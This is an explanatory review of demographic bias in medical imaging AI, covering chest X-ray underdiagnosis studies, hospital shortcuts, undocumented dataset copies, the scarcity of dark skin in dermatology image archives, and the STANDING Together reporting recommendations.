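Better labels exist on a small scale. For Stanford's *CheXpert* (2019), radiologists labelled separate sets of 200 and 500 studies for testing, and the best model beat at least two of three radiologists at detecting four conditions. Other expert-labelled collections often have fewer than 1,000 images, too few to train a deep network. The Nightingale collections use outcome labels, which record what later happened to the patient and so don't depend on a radiologist's opinion.

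### The underdiagnosis study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested whether models trained on these collections miss disease more often in some patients than in others. They trained a 121-layer DenseNet, a standard image network, separately on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and then on all three pooled, a total of 707,626 images. They split the images at random into training, tuning and test sets, keeping each patient in only one set. The test sets ranged from 6,373 images for ChestX-ray14 to 65,068 for the pooled data. The network received only the images, without the patients' age, sex or race. The team trained it on each collection five times, from different random starting points, and averaged the results. The models performed well by the usual measure, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86 averaged over all the labels.

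The study focused on the "no finding" label, which means that none of the disease labels is positive. The underdiagnosis rate for a group is the share of its sick patients whom the model classes as "no finding":

underdiagnosis rate = P(model predicts "no finding" | patient is in the group and has a disease label)

The overdiagnosis rate, conversely, is the share of patients labelled "no finding" whom the model classes as diseased. Both rates depend on the cut-off, the score above which the model's answer counts as "no finding". The team used a single cut-off for all patients, the one that gave the highest F1 score.

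In MIMIC-CXR, the model underdiagnosed women more often than men, people under 20 more often than older people, Black and Hispanic patients more often than white patients, and patients on Medicaid more often than those with other insurance. Patients in two of these groups usually had an even higher rate. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The table shows which groups had the highest underdiagnosis rate in each collection.

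| Most underdiagnosed | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| By age | Under 20 | 20–40 | Over 80 | Under 20 |
| Among women, by age | Under 20 | 20–40 | Under 20 | Under 20 |

Not all the gaps were large. In *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the work, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues described the CheXpert underdiagnosis rate as only slightly higher for women than for men. ChestX-ray14 is the exception, but its figure for people over 80 is weak because the test set had only 37 relevant images from that age group. Its images also come from patients NIH researchers had selected.

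In almost every comparison, the groups whose sick members the models most often labelled healthy were also the groups whose healthy members they least often flagged as sick. The errors therefore leaned towards calling these patients healthy. If noisier images or labels had caused more mistakes of every kind in these groups, overdiagnosis would have risen along with underdiagnosis. The team's explanation was that doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups, the labels carry this over, and the models amplify it.

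### Is the model biased, or the data?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data, and that at least part of the underdiagnosis pattern would appear even if no doctor had ever misdiagnosed anyone. They did not defend the models as fair.

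Their main example is the difference in disease rates by age. In CheXpert, the "no finding" label applies to 9% of X-rays of Black women over 40 and 21% of those of Black women under 40. For white women the figures are 7% and 15%. A model that can roughly tell a patient's age will take this into account. Suppose an X-ray is four times as typical of a healthy woman as of a sick one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the woman is healthy are then four times the odds for her group, which gives a probability of 28% for a Black woman over 40 and 52% for one under 40. If the model flags anyone below 40%, it flags the older woman and clears the younger one. If both are ill, it has underdiagnosed the younger one. It will underdiagnose young women in general and wrongly flag fewer healthy ones, so differing disease rates would also produce the one-sided errors that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found.

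Bernhardt and colleagues distinguish datasets in which groups differ only in disease rates or patient numbers from those in which the labels are wrong more often for one group. In the first case, the relationship between image and label is the same for everybody, and developers can correct the model by resampling, reweighting or adjusting cut-offs. But if doctors have systematically missed disease in one group, the same shadow on the lung may be labelled as disease in one patient and "no finding" in another. Adjusting the model cannot fix this, and the best remedy is to relabel the images.

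They also found that the test was circular. As with the missing blood tests in emergency patients, the test labels share any bias in the training labels, here because both came from the same random split. If the labels missed disease in Black patients, a model that learned to miss it too would seem fair, while one that correctly detected it would seem biased. Treating the measured gap as the model's own bias requires assuming that the test labels are right, but then the training labels are right too and cannot be the source of the bias.

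Mukherjee, Shen and Liu published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), in the same journal, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both critiques that year. In their original paper, they had already argued against the proposed remedy of separate cut-offs. Some combined groups are too small to give a reliable cut-off, the number of cut-offs multiplies with every trait added, and doctors would need to know each patient's group, although people do not report race consistently. They also held that the cause of a missed diagnosis makes no difference to the patient. If the software clears sick Black patients more often because disease is rarer in that group, those patients still wait longer for care.

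The 2021 study found that which group fares worse depends on the measure. Among patients whom the model cleared, the share who were ill tended to be lower for women than for men and lower for the young than for the old. In a hypothetical example, 600 of 1,000 young patients are ill, and a model clears 20% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. It clears 440 people, of whom 120, or 27%, are ill. Among 1,000 older patients, 900 are ill, and the model clears 10% of the ill and 60% of the healthy. It clears 150 people, of whom 90, or 60%, are ill. Sick young patients are twice as likely to be missed, but older patients who have been cleared are more than twice as likely to be ill as young patients who have been cleared. When disease rates differ between groups, only a perfect model can equalise all these error rates at once.

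Zhang and colleagues, whose team included two members of the original group, provided the most useful evidence on the dispute. They retrained models on MIMIC-CXR and again found a higher underdiagnosis rate for Black patients than for white patients at a fixed cut-off. But they found no significant difference in AUROC or in calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates. The models therefore separated healthy from diseased X-rays about as well for Black patients as for white patients, and the gap arose from where the scores fell relative to the cut-off. This favours differing disease rates as the explanation, at least for race in this dataset. That explanation fits age less well, because every model had a much lower AUROC for older patients.

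The team also had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the Stanford program had labelled "no finding", and the radiologist judged only 64.1% of the labels correct. The error rate did not differ by sex or ethnicity, so the software's mistakes are unlikely to explain the gaps between those groups. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, the rate was highest in the oldest patients, and random label errors can make a model look worse than it is. Label errors may therefore account for some of the poor AUROC for older people. This check cannot settle whether doctors underdiagnose Black patients, because the radiologist read reports, which omit any disease the original doctor missed.

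### Changing the mix of patients

If having too few patients from some groups causes the errors, adding more of them should help. Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) varied the share of men and women in chest X-ray training data. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, cutting a group's images often made the model worse for that group.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiments give this only moderate support. They trained models on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to recognise "no finding", a collapsed lung or a fracture, and compared nine methods of making them fairer across race, sex and age. The simplest was balancing, which repeats images from smaller groups during training until all groups carry equal weight. It beat ordinary training in some cases, mostly on AUROC. None of the more elaborate methods did better than balancing for the worst-off group. Methods that penalise a model for unequal error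 rates equalised them only when the penalty was so heavy that the model became worse for every group. They recommended judging models by how well they serve the worst-off group.

Adding a second hospital's images to the training data can make a model worse. Compton and colleagues used the four collections and nine labels (seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding"). In each of 108 comparisons, they trained one DenseNet to predict a label from one hospital's images and another from the same images plus a second hospital's, then tested both on held-out patients from the two hospitals. They sorted the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and scored each model by its accuracy in the group where it did worst.

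In 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), the model trained on images from two hospitals did worse than the model trained on images from one. This is surprising because the added images came from the hospital that supplied half of the test set. Some of the benefit in the other comparisons came from having more images. When Compton and colleagues shrank the combined training set to the size of the single-hospital one, the two-hospital model did worse in 51% of comparisons.

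They attribute this to a shortcut. X-rays carry traces of the hospital that took them, and networks pick these up so readily that even those trained only to detect disease could perfectly separate images from hospitals they had never seen. When MIMIC-CXR is combined with ChestX-ray14, pneumonia is five times as common in images with Boston traces as in those with NIH traces. A model can therefore lower its training error by leaning towards pneumonia for Boston images and against it for NIH images. It then does better on sick patients in Boston and healthy patients at NIH, but worse on healthy patients in Boston and sick patients at NIH.

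The results match this account. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where adding data from the second hospital did harm, accuracy rose in the groups that the shortcut gets right and fell in the groups that it gets wrong. In 44 of the 47, the group with the lowest accuracy was one that the shortcut gets wrong. The effect also depended on the disease. Extra data almost always helped with an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see. It seldom helped with pneumonia, which is harder to see, and often did serious harm. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on the hospital's traces when the disease is difficult to spot.

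Discarding images from one hospital to equalise the two hospitals' disease rates should remove the shortcut. This often helped, but it was unreliable where adding the second hospital's data had made the model worse, and the balanced model sometimes did worse than unbalanced models trained on one hospital or both.

Larrazabal's experiment suggests collecting more patients from whichever group is underrepresented, but Compton's shows that adding patients from a given hospital can make a model worse for some of the people treated there. The results probably differ because disease rates vary less between the sexes than between hospitals. Adding patients can cause this harm when a model can recognise which group an image comes from and the groups differ in how often they are ill. Both are true of age, so adding healthy young people to a collection of sick older ones could teach a model that young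 people are healthy.

Compton's result also seems to conflict with Pike's finding that, for intensive care records, a few thousand patients from many hospitals made better training data than far more patients from Boston. But Pike scored models with a more forgiving measure than Compton did. The number of hospitals may also matter, because knowing which hospital took an image is a strong clue about disease when there are only two hospitals, and probably a weaker one when there are hundreds.

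### Models trained on images and reports

Newer vision-language models skip label extraction and learn from X-rays paired with the full text of their reports. They can then compare a new image with any sentence. To check for pneumonia, the software measures whether the image is closer to "The patient has pneumonia" or to its opposite. In principle, such models could avoid the errors of the labelling software. Yang and colleagues tested whether they also avoid the gaps between groups. They evaluated CheXzero, which was trained on MIMIC-CXR, on the four collections and on VinDr, a set of 5,323 radiologist-labelled X-rays from Hanoi, Vietnam.

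On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero detected three findings as well as or better than three radiologists who read the same images. Its AUROC was 0.938 for fluid around the lungs, 0.919 for cloudy areas in the lungs and 0.917 for a widened centre of the chest. However, its miss rates varied much more between groups than the radiologists' did. The images were labelled by radiologists rather than software, which answers part of Bernhardt's objection. But the sample is small, and if it has the same make-up as the rest of CheXpert, about 36 of the images show Black patients.

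On MIMIC-CXR, the model repeated the pattern found in 2021, wrongly labelling sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. In the hand-labelled part of PadChest, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that were reasonably common and that the model detected reasonably well. Miss rates differed by more than 5 points between men and women for 31 of these findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of them. Some of the extreme gaps are based on few images, such as the 100-point age gap for a breathing tube in the neck, which appeared in only 163 images.

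The model also picks up patients' sex, age and race. Yang and colleagues chose 480 MIMIC-CXR images with equal numbers from each group and trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's internal representation of them. It identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, people aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists with more than ten years of experience could usually tell sex, did much worse on age and were barely better than chance on race. The classifier's results do not prove that CheXzero uses this information in a diagnosis, but they make the explanations based on disease rates and shortcuts more plausible, because both require a model that can recognise the group.

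They then compared CheXzero with a conventional DenseNet trained on labels. On MIMIC-CXR, the two had similar AUROCs for "no finding" (0.85 and 0.84), and CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups. On the other four collections, the conventional model generally had smaller gaps, so a developer who tested only on MIMIC-CXR's Boston patients could have chosen the model that was less fair in most other places. Adding the patient's sex, age or race to the sentence given to CheXzero narrowed the gaps for "no finding" and for cloudy areas in the lungs, but not for pneumonia.

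Chavoshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested three more general-purpose X-ray models (Rad-DINO, CheXagent and one from Google) on 1,304,022 images, more than all four public collections combined. They too reported that underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis differed between demographic groups.

### Finding groups that nobody recorded

All of these studies compared groups that were already recorded in the data, but a model may fail most badly for patients who share something that no one recorded. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in an extended version of CheXpert that includes details such as body mass index and other diseases.

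They trained a network on 178,684 images to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281. To find the groups, they first passed each X-ray through CLIP, a general model trained on ordinary photographs and captions, which turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. They added the network's prediction for the X-ray, and a clustering program sorted the images into 15 groups by similarity. The procedure does not use the true diagnosis, so a hospital could run it on new patients before they are diagnosed.

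| | 17 recorded groups | 15 discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lowest to highest | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |

In one discovered group, made up largely of heavy men, the network detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. Splitting the patients by sex alone would not have revealed this, since the network's sensitivity was 48% for men and 46% for women. In another group it classified nearly everyone as having an enlarged heart, and Bissoto and colleagues could not link that group to anything in the records. A third group contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the network to do better on that group raised its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on sick and on healthy patients) from 70.0% to 73.2% on the test images known to show a pacemaker, though there were only about 200 of these.

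Part of the difference between the two columns comes from the method. The program clusters images partly by the network's own prediction, so it tends to group X-rays the network scored high separately from those it scored low. Sensitivity is then almost automatically high in the first group and low in the second. The differences are real for the patients concerned, but the range from 0.10 to 0.98 exaggerates how much the search revealed about patients rather than about the network's scores.

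The angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes and other devices on the chest best explained the discovered groups, while race and ethnicity explained little. The heart looks bigger in an image taken from front to back than in one taken from back to front, and the network caught 46% of enlarged hearts in front-to-back images and 59% in back-to-front images. It caught 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients, but it also wrongly flagged healthy Black patients more often. This does not contradict the 2021 results, which concerned a different label, but it means that nobody can assume which group a given model will fail.

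### Copies without patient details

Such checks need records of who the patients are, which are often the first thing lost when somebody copies a dataset. Many developers get their data from Kaggle and Hugging Face, websites where anyone can upload a dataset. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) counted the copies of popular medical image collections on Kaggle in October 2024.

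| | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on Kaggle | 47 | 47 | 13 |
| Copies that state a licence | 19.1% | 59.6% | 46.2% |
| Copies with any description | 10.6% | 97.9% | 23.1% |

Uploaders often keep only the images and disease labels needed to train a model. If they leave out age and sex, nobody can compare the model's performance across age groups and sexes, and researchers cannot reliably recover these details by looking at the X-rays. Checking for the kind of shortcut that Compton and colleagues found also requires knowing which hospital or scanner each image came from.

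Losing the patient number causes further problems. MIMIC-CXR has almost six images per patient on average. A programmer who doesn't know which images come from the same patient will split them at random, often putting one patient's images in both the training and test sets. If 80% of images go to training, a patient with six images, one of them in the test set, has only about a 0.03% chance (0.2 to the fifth power) of having none in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising patients it has already seen. In MIMIC-CXR the patient number is also the only link to race and insurance, which are stored in MIMIC-IV, so a copy without it can't be checked for the gaps that the 2021 study reported.

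Kaggle ranks search results partly by a "usability" score, which is based on things such as a cover image, a licence and a description of the columns. The score doesn't take into account who the patients were, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets that scored 100%. On Hugging Face, they found a copy of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation and no mention of where it came from. PhysioNet's editors, by contrast, check each submission and can send it back if the documentation is incomplete.

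## Skin image archives with few patients of dark skin

The people who built the public skin image collections seldom recorded skin colour. Researchers could test chest X-ray models for racial gaps once they had race data for the patients, but most skin images come with no equivalent record. For years, this made the suspected shortage of dark skin hard to measure.

Most of these collections exist to train software to recognise skin cancer, especially melanoma. Melanoma is a cancer of the pigment-producing cells, and doctors can usually cure it if they find it early.

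### Where the pictures come from

The best-known source is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of universities and companies. Its stated aim is to use digital imaging "to help reduce melanoma mortality" (quoted in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation*, 2022). Nearly all the archive's pictures are dermoscopic, meaning that a doctor took them through a lit magnifier that shows structures just under the skin's surface.

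Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, catalogued every public skin cancer collection they could find. The table totals their figures for the 60,189 images then in the archive's gallery.

| Country | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 19,724 | 32.8% |
| United States | 11,108 | 18.5% |
| Australia | 10,333 | 17.2% |
| Austria and Australia (the HAM10000 set) | 10,015 | 16.6% |
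| Austria | 4,374 | 7.3% |
| Not reported | 4,635 | 7.7% |

The archive's purpose largely explains this list. Melanoma is much more common in people with light skin, and the hospitals that treat many cases, such as those in Sydney, Vienna, Barcelona and New York, own dermatoscopes and routinely photograph suspicious moles. They also photograph the same patients repeatedly. The archive's 2020 release contains 33,126 pictures of only 2,056 patients, about 16 each, from five hospital groups.

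The focus on melanoma also left out most skin diseases. The 2020 release contains only growths, 98% of them benign. It has no images of eczema, ringworm or scabies, which are among the most common reasons people see a doctor about their skin.

The other public collections also add less variety than their number suggests. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, pooled 29 of them, with 1,135,082 images in total, and measured how similar the collections were. Several pairs were nearly indistinguishable, including an ISIC competition set and the hospital collection it drew on. A developer who trains on one and tests on the other may report a test on the same hospital's patients as external validation.

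### The Fitzpatrick scale

Most studies of skin colour in medical AI use the Fitzpatrick scale, which the American dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in the 1970s to choose doses for ultraviolet treatment. It sorts people by how their skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Researchers usually treat types I and II as light skin, III and IV as intermediate, and V and VI as brown or black.

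The Fitzpatrick scale is an indirect measure of skin colour because it is based on sunburn, and two people with the same shade of skin may burn differently. It also has only two categories for all the darker shades. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the scale was never meant as a general measure of skin tone and that comparative studies have questioned whether its results are valid and repeatable.

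The recorded share of patients with dark skin also depends on who labels the skin type. In the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), a Google collection of photographs sent in by the public, some contributors reported their own type, dermatologists estimated it from the pictures, and trained assistants matched the pictures to the Monk scale, a newer set of ten skin shades. Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* that 16.4% of the contributors who answered the question chose type V or VI, while dermatologists put 5.8% of cases in those types. For type VI alone, the figures were 6.6% and 0.6%. Only half of the contributors answered, so the two percentages do not describe exactly the same people, but the ratings also differed for many individual images.

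The Monk ratings depended on where the rater lived. Assistants in the United States rated 3.8% of the pictures as one of the five darkest shades, while assistants in India rated 8.0% of the same pictures that way. The Indian raters also chose the lightest shade more than twice as often. Anyone comparing collections by skin type should therefore check how each obtained its ratings, because the method can change the share of pictures rated as dark skin by a factor of two or more.

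### What nobody wrote down

Wen and colleagues found 21 collections that anyone could download, with 106,950 images in total. About three quarters of the images had age and sex recorded, but only 2,236 (2.1%) had skin type and 1,415 (1.3%) had ethnicity. Of the 14 collections that gave a country, 11 came entirely from Europe, North America or Oceania, and none included images from Africa.

One more collection gave skin type for its 200 images only as a group, which brought the number with a known skin type to 2,436. Ten of these showed type V skin and one showed type VI. Ward and colleagues' breakdown by collection implies that all eleven came from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian set. None of the 1,585 images with any information on ethnicity showed a person of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background.

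The count of eleven covers only the 2.3% of images with a recorded skin type, though people often quote it as if it described the whole field. Given where the other 104,514 images came from, it is very unlikely that a large share of them show dark skin, but the records are not enough to calculate the percentage or to tell whether a model does worse on dark skin.

Gröger and colleagues have since estimated the missing skin types by training a model on the images with a recorded type and applying it to nearly all the rest. By this estimate, types V and VI make up 5.8% of the 1.1 million public images, against 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. Children make up 3.0% of the images and 31.2% of visits. As a check, five dermatologists rated 150 cases, and they agreed with the model more often than with one another, which supports the model's estimates but casts some doubt on the ratings. Gröger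 and colleagues also found that the number of different diagnoses the collections cover each year is still rising for light skin but has stayed close to zero for types V and VI.

Other researchers calculate skin tone from the pixels. The usual formula, the individual typology angle, is

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

where L is the lightness of the skin around the lesion and b measures how yellow it is. Larger angles mean lighter skin. With L at 70 and b at 15, the angle is about 53 degrees, which counts as light. If the same person sits for a badly lit photograph and L drops to 40, the angle is about −34 degrees, which counts as the darkest band.

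*A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) applied this method to 17,728 ISIC images and put 1,407 of them, or 7.9%, in types V and VI. It reports 223 melanomas in this group, eight in type V and 215 in type VI. That split is hard to believe, and dim pictures of lighter skin may account for much of it. The paper's melanoma counts for all skin types add up to 3,160, almost exactly the size of its combined category of melanomas and ordinary moles (3,165), so many of the 223 are probably moles. The true number of melanomas on dark skin may be far smaller.

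### The Diverse Dermatology Images

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) at Stanford built a test set with known skin types and reliable diagnoses, described in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They began with patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino and had had a skin lesion biopsied at Stanford's clinics since 2010. Clinic staff had photographed each lesion from about 15 centimetres away, usually with a phone, and a pathologist had examined the tissue under a microscope. Two dermatologists determined each patient's skin type from the visit notes and photographs.

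The team then matched each lesion on skin of type V or VI with a lesion of the same diagnosis on skin of type I or II. The second patient had to be of the same sex, within ten years of the same age, and diagnosed within the same three years, because phone cameras improved over the decade. If no patient met these criteria, the team accepted a similar diagnosis so that the proportion of cancers stayed the same. This produced 207 images of dark skin, 48 of them cancers, and 208 images of light skin, 49 of them cancers. Another 241 images show skin of types III and IV, which the team did not match.

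Without matching, a model might do worse on dark skin only because those patients had rarer or more difficult diseases. The team tested three published models, each at the cut-off that had worked best on its original data.

| AUROC | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM10000 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| All the Stanford images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Types I–II | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
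| Types V–VI | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Types I–II, after retraining | – | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Types V–VI, after retraining | – | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm was no better than guessing on dark skin. It caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin, or about 11 of 48. ModelDerm caught 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin, or about 6 of 48. The model trained on HAM10000 called most lesions benign regardless of skin type.

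Every model also did badly on light skin, so skin colour cannot explain the whole drop in performance. The Stanford set includes rare diseases that were missing from the training data, and excluding them raised the AUROC of ModelDerm to 0.74, DeepDerm to 0.64 and the HAM10000 model to 0.71. On the common diseases alone, ModelDerm, which was trained on images of white and Asian patients, did about as well on dark skin as on light. The other two, trained mostly on images of white patients, still did worse on dark skin. The HAM10000 model had also been trained only on dermoscopic images but was tested on ordinary photographs. The lesions were also hard to classify, since doctors seldom remove a mole that is obviously harmless.

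Daneshjou and colleagues then used the Stanford images to retrain the two models whose inner workings they could access. Both improved on every skin type, and the gap between light and dark skin disappeared. Without the new images, training methods meant to make DeepDerm fairer had not closed the gap, much as the elaborate methods did no better than simple balancing on chest X-rays. The retrained models still scored well below their original results, though. The new training images also came from the same clinics as the test images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would stay closed in another hospital.

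The team also asked three dermatologists to judge from the photographs alone whether each lesion was cancer. By majority vote, they caught 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. With rare diseases left out, they caught 93% and 62%. Many collections take their labels from this kind of reading, so adding photographs of dark skin may also add wrong labels, as adding oximeter readings would. Biopsy avoids this problem, but only for lesions that someone decided to remove. In the collections that Wen and colleagues reviewed, a laboratory had confirmed the diagnosis for 69% of the cancers and 20% of all images.

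*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies and found that accuracy was usually higher for skin types I to III than for types IV to VI. Accuracy also fell substantially when the pictures came from community clinics or smartphones.

### Other ways to collect pictures

The Stanford team searched a clinic's old records, which gave them dependable diagnoses but limited them to people who had seen a Stanford dermatologist. Other groups have collected images from the public, or from countries that the older archives left out. The table compares four of the resulting sets, using Ward and colleagues' figures except for the Stanford skin types.

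| | Origin of the pictures | Types V–VI | Cancers and pre-cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Dermatology Images | Stanford clinics | 31.6% | 26.7% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Online atlases | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| SCIN | US internet users | 16.4% (own report), 5.8% (dermatologists) | 1.4% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Patients in Brazil, by smartphone | 0.7% | 79.2% |

Google collected images for SCIN by advertising beside searches for phrases such as "rash pictures" on mobile phones in the United States. Adults who clicked could consent, upload one to three photographs and answer questions about themselves. Google showed the advertisement to 656,674 people, of whom 90,445 clicked on it and 5,749 sent pictures. After the team removed spam, duplicates and unsafe images, 5,033 contributions remained, with 10,408 images. More than half of the contributions concerned a problem that had started within the past week,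 and about nine in ten showed allergic, inflammatory or infectious conditions, the kinds missing from ISIC.

This collection also shows volunteer bias. Two thirds of the contributors who gave their sex were women, and half of those who gave their age were under 40. A third of those who reported their race or ethnicity gave an answer other than white, but Black, Hispanic and Asian people were still underrepresented compared with the census. Ward and colleagues did not target any group, and concluded that covering the darkest skin shades would require either collecting images worldwide or deliberate recruitment.

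The labels are weaker than Stanford's because one to three dermatologists listed possible diagnoses for each contribution without an examination or biopsy. A single dermatologist with no information about the patient could suggest a diagnosis for 59% of the images. With three dermatologists and full answers from the contributor, the figure was 93%.

In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) measure how reliable such labels are. Of 716 SCIN cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, all three judged the pictures good enough to diagnose in only 318. In the 78 of these where Dolphin and Knowles could work out who had given which diagnosis, one dermatologist's first choice matched the combined first choice of the other two 29% of the time. The 78 cases were harder than average, so agreement would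 probably be higher across the whole collection.

Dolphin and Knowles also ran three inexpensive general-purpose AI models on the 78 cases. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, matched the combined first choice 29% of the time, the same rate as a dermatologist. When a match required only that at least one suggested diagnosis appear on either colleague's list, the dermatologist did slightly better, at 74% against 68%. Adding the patient's age, skin type and symptoms made Gemini worse on all four measures and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 better on all four. About 18 of the 78 people had reported having type V or VI skin, too few to show whether the models worked as well for them as for the others.

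Skin image archives collected outside rich countries can still include few patients with dark skin. PAD-UFES-20 has 2,298 pictures from 1,373 patients in Brazil, a country with a large Black and mixed-race population, but fewer than one in a hundred of the pictures with a recorded skin type showed type V or VI. Four in five of all the pictures show cancers or pre-cancers. These are more common on light skin, so a programme that looks for them will tend to find light-skinned patients even in a mixed population.

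*PASSION for Dermatology* (2024) describes an image set designed from the start to cover pigmented skin in sub-Saharan Africa. A Swiss foundation paid for it, and the team trained and tested a baseline model on the images for others to compare theirs against. The set covers a limited range of conditions, which the team plans to widen. A newer set, DermaCon-IN, covers skin disorders in India.

*DermAI* (2025) describes a phone app that checks the quality of each picture as the user takes it. After two years the collection held 3,401 images of only 200 lesions, about 17 per lesion. It therefore covers at most 200 patients, however varied their skin, and only 30 images show melanoma. The number of images is a poor guide to coverage here and in the 2020 ISIC release.

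### Skin colour or unfamiliar disease?

Dark skin, infections and rashes are often more common among patients who live far from the big melanoma clinics than among ISIC's patients. If a model fails on patients far from these clinics, either their skin tone or their conditions could be the cause, and the remedies differ.

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of skin colour from the effect of disease. They kept three broader models and a network trained on 35,346 cancer-focused images fixed, and trained only a simple final classifier on top for each dataset. They used the Stanford images, which show similar diseases across skin types, to measure the effect of skin colour, and SCIN, which includes rashes and infections, to measure the effect of disease. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged here over all the categories.

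| | Familiar growths | SCIN | Gap between skin types, Stanford images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained network | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 (general images) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The cancer-trained network's score fell by 0.41 on SCIN's seven categories, where guessing would score 0.14. Even DINOv3, which had no medical training, did better there. The gap between the skin types with the best and worst results was smaller than this drop, and it did not always favour lighter skin, since the cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar disease matters more than skin colour, and that collecting more images of dark skin will not be enough unless they also cover different diseases.

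The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The Stanford task has two answers and the SCIN task has seven, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's, which can never be negative, so with only 55 to 77 test images per group, even a perfectly fair model would show a gap by chance. A more important error makes the gap look smaller, because the final classifier had trained on Stanford patients of every skin type. That is a light version of the retraining that closed the gap for Daneshjou and colleagues. The experiment therefore measures the gap that remains after a model has trained on images of dark skin, and is weak evidence about models that never have.

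The Stanford results also showed that rare diseases account for part of the fall in performance. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in the 2019 ISIC competition, the best entry's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on a more varied set, and that diagnoses missing from the training data were especially difficult. Kunwor and colleagues found a partial remedy. With ten labelled SCIN examples per category, the two dermatology models did at least as well as with the full training set, though their best score was still only 0.41. Both test sets come from the United States, so the results don't show that this would work in a clinic in Malawi or Bihar.

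### STANDING Together

Wen and colleagues called for a common standard for what makers of skin datasets should report. Several of them, including the review's two senior authors, Xiaoxuan Liu and Rubeta Matin, later helped write one for health data in general. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the 29 recommendations of STANDING Together, a project that drew on more than 350 people from 58 countries. A panel of 194 people voted on the drafts online, and 26 people then met in Birmingham, England, for two days in June 2023 to settle the final text. An item needed 70% of the votes to stay in.

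The first 18 recommendations are for dataset makers, who should supply a summary, explain why the dataset exists and how to get access, and describe where the data came from and what its limits are. For hospital data, that means naming the setting and the place and explaining how patients pay for care there. If a dataset draws on older ones, as many skin collections do, its makers should identify them. They should also state what information is missing. An archive could still publish photographs without recording skin type, but its makers would have to list the absence as a limitation.

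The other 11 recommendations are for people who use datasets to build or test medical AI. These users should identify groups known or suspected to fare worse with the condition, including groups defined by several traits together, and check how the model performs for them. For a melanoma detector, one such group is people with dark skin, whose skin cancers doctors tend to find later. Users should also record the choices they made about data and models, and explain any recommendation they could not meet.

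The recommendations are voluntary. Alderman and colleagues leave it to regulators, funders and journals to decide whether to require them, and describe the list as a prompt for inquiry rather than a checklist. The recommendations cannot recover data that nobody recorded, but they could have led the makers of the older archives to state that they did not know their patients' skin types.

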